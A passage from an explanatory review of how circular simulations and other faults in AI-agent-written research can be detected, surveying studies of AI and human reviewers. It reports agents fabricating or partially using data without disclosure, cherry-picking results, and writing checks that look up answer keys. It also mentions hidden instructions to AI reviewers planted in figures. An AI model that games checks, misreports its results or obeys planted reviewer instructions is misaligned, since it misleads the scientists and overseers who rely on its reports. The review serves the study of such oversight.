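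None of these figures measures how well the Judge detects circular simulations. The Judge would probably accept a falling-ball program that started at the steady speed if the specification asked for that starting speed, since the solution would satisfy the equations and stay within physical limits. A language model writes the specification, and it got the equations wrong for four of 20 deliberately ambiguous requests. Yang's paper says in one passage that the Judge caught all four errors and in another that it caught 75 per cent.

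Yang also proposes changing a parameter by 5 per cent and flagging the result if the solution changes by more than half. The test is meant to find unstable problems, and he hasn't tried it yet. A circular simulation would look stable because its output wouldn't change at all. The Judge would need a second rule that flags results that stay the same when an input that should affect them changes.

### Asking for attempts to refute the claim

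*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) proposes a falsification-first standard for claims that rest on analysis without new experiments. Agents would have to deliver each claim with the best attempt to prove it wrong. Researchers have long known they should make such attempts, but these take time, and agents have made them much faster.

In a demonstration of how easily an agent can support a chosen conclusion, two agents analyzed the same American health survey. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. Both succeeded using defensible methods. The first found that depression scores fell by 0.045 points for every 10 units of vitamin D. The second found a rise of 0.005 points, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.05 to a rise of 0.06. That range includes the first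 agent's estimate, so the results conflict less than the conclusions do. The example is still good evidence that an agent's instructions can determine which conclusion it reports.

The standard needs an extra condition for simulations, because an agent could run the circular gate program with a hundred different noise settings, keep V high enough each time, and truthfully report that the claim about the pulse had survived. These attempts should count only if at least one run removes or spoils the pulse and the check fails. Fa and Culjak also want journals to require a runnable copy of the analysis, so that reviewers can use their own agents to try to break the main claim. With a copy of the gate program, a reviewer could set the pulse length to zero herself.

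## Checking the report against the run, and how well reviewers do it

Most readers of an AI-written study see only the finished report. They can look for hints that a simulation is circular, but they need the agent's run record to confirm a suspicion.

### Warning signs in the text

Suppose the engineer who asked about the 50-nanosecond pulse receives this sentence:

> We validated the pulse in simulation, and it performs the controlled-Z gate with a fidelity of 0.97, well above the required 0.9.

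If the number came from the circular 15-line program, an honest version would be:

> We mixed the ideal output state with 4 per cent random noise, which gives a fidelity of 0.97. The calculation did not use the length or strength of the pulse, so it does not test whether the pulse performs the gate.

Both versions report the same fidelity. The first should make the engineer suspicious because it uses the word "validated" without mentioning a measurement. It also leaves out the coupling strength, which anyone would need to calculate the phase.

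The table lists these two signs and three others. All five can have innocent explanations, so they are reasons to ask for the run record, not proof that a simulation is circular.

| Sign | How a circular simulation produces it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The result is too exact | The program copies the expected answer | The program uses an exact formula |
| Repeated runs don't vary at all | The result ignores whatever changes between runs | The calculation involves no chance |
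| No run fails | The check can't fail | The author tested only easy cases |
| "Validated" appears without a measurement | The program compares its output with its own assumption | The author means verification |
| Process parameters are missing | The calculation never used them | They are in an appendix |

Sometimes a reader can work back from the published numbers to the assumption. If a report on the gate gives a fidelity of 0.97 and a highest CHSH value of 2.715, the formulas from the worked example convert both to a quality V of 0.96. A noiseless 40-nanosecond pulse gives 0.928 and 2.760, which convert to 0.90 and 0.98, so no single V could have produced both. Two results that convert to the same round V suggest that somebody typed it in. A real chip whose only fault was random noise would also give matching values of V, though probably not such a round number.

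A reported score can also be higher than the data should allow. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, asked two AI research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, to develop programs that sort strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule. They secretly flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels at random, so even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should have scored about 80 or 70 per cent respectively. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100 per cent in three of its 20 runs and 97 per cent in a fourth. In those runs it had used only part of the data or made up its own, and its papers did not always disclose this.

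But a fault like this doesn't always produce a suspicious score. Agent Laboratory also made up a dataset in one run without disclosing it, but it reported 66 per cent where the limit was 70, so nobody could have spotted the fault from the score.

### The paper alone, or the paper with its records

Luo and colleagues examined four faults in all and tested how well an AI judge could detect each one, first from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code. The last two columns give the share of projects that the judge classified correctly.

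| Fault | How they tested the two systems for it | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Offered 20 datasets of graded difficulty under scrambled names | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage, or training on the test data | Flipped labels to limit the honest score | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing metrics | Offered two equally good measures that would disagree | 49.0% | 73.5% |
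| Selecting results afterwards | Reversed the test scores of five candidate experiments | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Neither of the two systems trained on the test data, and Luo and colleagues found no sign that either picked a metric because it made the results look better. The clearest fault was in how the systems chose which experiment to report. When the test scores agreed with the training and validation results, The AI Scientist v2 never chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results. After Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores, it chose that experiment 49 per cent of the time. A system that selects results this way can produce a report with no failed runs even if many failed.

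For the detection test, they assembled 200 projects for each fault, half of which contained it. When a fault was rare or absent, they planted it. To create data leakage, for example, they rewrote the code so that the training data included the test data, and altered the logs to match. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received rules for detecting the fault in question.

With the paper alone, the judge did no better than chance. With the logs and code, it caught 78 per cent of the faulty projects but also flagged 30 per cent of the sound ones. That false-alarm rate would be a serious problem if faults were less common than in the test. If 100 out of 1,000 papers were faulty, the judge would flag 78 of them and 270 sound ones, so only 22 per cent of its warnings would be correct.

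The planted leakage is the closest of the four to a circular simulation, because a program that has seen the test answers can score well whether or not it has learned the rule. Accuracy also improved most for leakage, which is indirect evidence that logs and code would help reviewers find circular simulations too.

Luo and colleagues recommended that journals require logs and code with any AI-generated paper. Some later systems build this kind of check into the research process. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), a reviewer from a different model family reruns the agent's study from its records before the agent revises the paper. By contrast, in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), the final reviewers received only the manuscript, without the source code or raw data, so they could not have traced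 a fidelity back to its inputs.

Kasirzadeh and Shah have since worked with Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues on testing the human authors instead. *greCAPTCHA* (2026) develops a supervised exam that asks people about a paper they have submitted. In a trial with 31 researchers, the exam scores distinguished papers the participants had written from those they had not, with an accuracy measure of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such an exam might reveal that an author can't explain where a fidelity of 0.97 came from, but it would not test the simulation itself.

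### Tracing numbers to their source

When a report and its run record disagree, a reviewer may first suspect that the agent invented its results. In *Beyond fabrication*, Mosab Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested this suspicion on the *Into the Unknown* submissions, most of which failed the benchmark's integrity test. They re-analysed all 540 of the official judge's verdicts, four for each submission.

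The most common failures were mismatches between the paper and the work. Of the criteria that compared the code with the paper, 52 per cent failed, compared with only 1 per cent of those on hard-coded values. One paper reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. Another described a model term that the final simulation never applied. If that paper had concluded that the term made no difference, its argument would have been circular.

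Alfaqeeh and colleagues then traced 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results, and 158 came from the right source. The other 53 were unsupported, but 47 of them appeared in the agent's files under a different experiment, measure or run. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimated that about four in five unsupported numbers were misplaced in this way. For example, one paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but the value came from the baseline run.

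The other six numbers appeared nowhere in the available files. Even these may not be made up, because an agent can take a number from earlier literature or calculate one without saving it.

A program that only searches the files for each reported number would accept nearly all the misplaced ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the label on the matching entry in the results. In simplified notation, the score is

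s = shared words / √(words in either × words in the paper's passage)

Suppose the passage contains 16 relevant words and the entry's label contains six. If they share four, they contain 18 different words in total, and the score is 4/√(18 × 16), or 0.24. If they share only one, the score is 0.05. The checker requires at least 0.12.

The checker also repeats the search with ten slightly wrong numbers as decoys. For a reported value of 0.4583, the decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the reported value only if it scores higher than every decoy, which guards against chance matches in a large set of files.

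Human labellers agreed with the checker on 78 of the 85 numbers it certified (92 per cent). But the checker certified only about a quarter of the results in the papers, and most of the rest were traceable too. A missing certificate is therefore a reason to look further, not evidence that a number is false. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human labellers, recognised many more of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source.

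The checker also revealed a weakness in the official grading. GPT-6-Astra, the judge, gave Claude Opus 5.5's submissions high marks for integrity, but the checker certified only 14 per cent of the numbers in them, compared with 63 per cent in GPT-5.6-Sol's. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge looked at a few headline numbers, which Opus 5.5 usually reported correctly, but they did not label enough of the model's other numbers to be sure.

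The pass rate also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions with the official instructions, it passed 12, twice as many as GPT-6-Astra had. Both judges ranked the OpenAI agents first, Anthropic's agents next, and the open-weight agents last. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Nobody compared the disputed verdicts with an expert's, so neither pass rate is known to be correct.

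None of this tracing can detect circularity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues warn that their checker "certifies provenance, not correctness", and that a recorded result may come from a flawed experiment. If the circular gate program saved 0.97 under the label "fidelity of simulated pulse", the checker could certify that number.

### Finding planted errors

AI reviewers have improved greatly since Luo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured the improvement on economics papers that estimate the effects of policies such as taxes and subsidies. They developed CRED, a classification of research errors, and used it to build a benchmark that measures recall, the share of true errors that a reviewer finds.

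The first reasoning models, in early 2025, found about 30 per cent of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 per cent. The cost of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99 per cent figure is for papers with a single error. Recall fell when a paper contained several, and the models' confidence scores were too unreliable to show when a person could skip the check. Recall also has to be read alongside precision, the share of objections that are correct, because a reviewer could achieve perfect recall by objecting to every sentence. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision on an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so there is no precision figure for the model that scored 99 per cent.

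Precision is harder to measure because someone has to check each objection. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten papers and says its approach can't measure precision. It also notes that a University of Chicago group recovered 71.6 per cent of planted errors across eight subject areas, well below the best CRED result. The errors and papers differ, so this gap doesn't show which reviewers were better.

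*To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both the precision and the recall of an AI tool that looks for mistakes in machine-learning papers. For precision, people checked all 316 problems the tool had flagged in 60 published papers. For recall, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers. Such a study takes more labour, but it shows that precision can be measured if people check the flagged problems.

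Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Changing one number in a finished paper can leave a contradiction with the rest of the text. A circular simulation may contain no such contradiction, because its code, figures and conclusion can all rest on the same assumption.

### 936 agents reviewing one another

In a November 2026 preprint, Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues studied AI reviewers assessing new research. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote and reviewed one another's studies over twelve weeks. Most of the experiments trained or tested language models rather than simulating physical systems.

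One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65. Its referees, who read only the text, identified the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. The likelihood ratio is (11/16)/(10/16), or 1.1, so their objection was almost no evidence that a draft was still broken.

When the referees stopped work because credits had run out, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious problem in each. One submission's verifier looked up the answer key. Another's prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover. In the third, a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

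These are the closest real cases to circular simulations in any of the reviewing studies here. All three would have produced good results whether or not the model had the ability under test. But the editor read only three submissions, too few to estimate how common the fault was.

The editor's warning also led another agent to check its own work. It found that benchmark answers had leaked into its experiment and withdrew the submission. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 per cent, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

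Running code helped separate serious criticisms from harmless ones. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 (20%) of the 120 they had called minor. The referees' labels were informative, but they did not reliably predict which criticisms would overturn the conclusion.

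The guest editor's scripts were more informative than recalculating the published result would have been, because each one tested a particular reason why the conclusion might be wrong. Agents in the study audited headline findings by recomputing them from saved output files, and they reproduced every finding they tested, but a circular result would pass the same audit.

Many of the agents also used the same model families, and Maier reports that they shared blind spots. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, describes a similar problem in a protein-design competition. A separate reviewing agent helped but did not guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions.

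*Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. That finding needs some caution because the ratings came from two Gemini models that read the papers without running the code, and the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory. In a separate test, all 21 text-only judge set-ups failed a basic check that used papers with their words scrambled.

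### Reviewers that respond to the wording

An AI reviewer may also reward a paper for how it is written. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had language models rewrite 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, without doing any new experiments. The rewrites cost about 25 cents each and raised the average score from AI reviewers by 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

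The rewritten papers used more cautious words, such as "may" and "suggests", and more emphatic ones, such as "robust" and "consistent". Some also contained invented interpretations of the results. An agent could hide the warning signs in a circular report in the same way, by replacing "validated" with "simulated", listing the pulse settings and adding a plausible error bar. The report would look better, but the fidelity still would not depend on the pulse.

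Torres also notes that some people have hidden instructions to AI reviewers inside published figures. Rewriting is harder to prohibit than hidden instructions, because many conferences allow authors to use AI to improve their prose.

These results don't contradict the high recall on CRED. Baumann and colleagues measured reviewers' scores, not the errors they found, and a reviewer could find an error in a well-written paper and still give it a higher score. Their results are good evidence against using an AI score as a measure of scientific quality, but weaker evidence about whether an AI reviewer can find a specific fault in code.

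They also found that AI reviewers agreed with one another much more than with people. The correlation between two AI reviewers' scores was 0.49, compared with 0.15 between AI and human scores. Three favourable AI reviews may therefore be weaker evidence than three favourable reviews from people with different expertise.

Human reviewers are unreliable in other ways. Baumann and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, in which roughly half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from different reviewers. They argue that human errors partly cancel out across reviewers, while AI errors tend to coincide. Their argument is a good reason to prefer a varied panel, but it doesn't show that human reviewers find more errors. In a survey at the AAAI 2026 conference, participants rated AI reviews above human ones for identifying technical errors,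 though they also thought the AI reviews contained more errors of their own.

People may not have time to check the code. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes agents that took a few weeks to produce work that their human supervisors expected to spend months reviewing. It cites a survey in which 46 per cent of scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. A laboratory with hundreds of AI-written studies would have to choose which to examine.

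### Has anyone planted a circular simulation?

None of these researchers reports measuring how often reviewers catch a planted circular simulation. Luo and colleagues planted data leakage in machine-learning projects, and CRED covers economics papers that estimate effects from data. The agent editor found three real cases that resembled circular simulations, but nobody knows how many it would have missed in a larger set.

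The closest test with planted errors comes from chip design. Engineers check a new chip by comparing its behaviour with a reference model, but the tests may pass even if the chip breaks its written specification. In *Verify the Verifier*, Houngninou and colleagues (2026) inserted 564 bugs into four chip components and identified 68 that the tests exercised but appeared to miss.

Their system used a language model to compare records of the passing runs with the specification. It confirmed 41 of the 68 as real violations, using formal checks that failed on the faulty design and passed on the original. This shows that an AI reviewer can find faults behind a passing check when it has a run record and an independent specification. But the chip tests could catch many other bugs, unlike the check in a circular simulation. A simulation may also have no independent specification to compare it with.

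A direct test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could take a sound simulation, such as the time-evolution program for the gate, and write a circular version that copies the target state. Both programs give a fidelity of 1 for a 50-nanosecond pulse, so the researchers could attach the same report to both. They would show one group of reviewers only the report, give a second group the code as well, and let a third group run the program with different pulses.

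Reviewers with only the report would do no better than guessing, since the two reports would be identical. The second group's improvement over the first would measure how much reading the code helps, and the third group's improvement over the second would measure how much running it adds. Luo and colleagues' prompts specified which fault to look for, but the researchers should not tell reviewers this. They should also include harmless idealisations, such as the perfect comparison state in Ismail and colleagues' study, so that a reviewer who objects to every simplification scores poorly.
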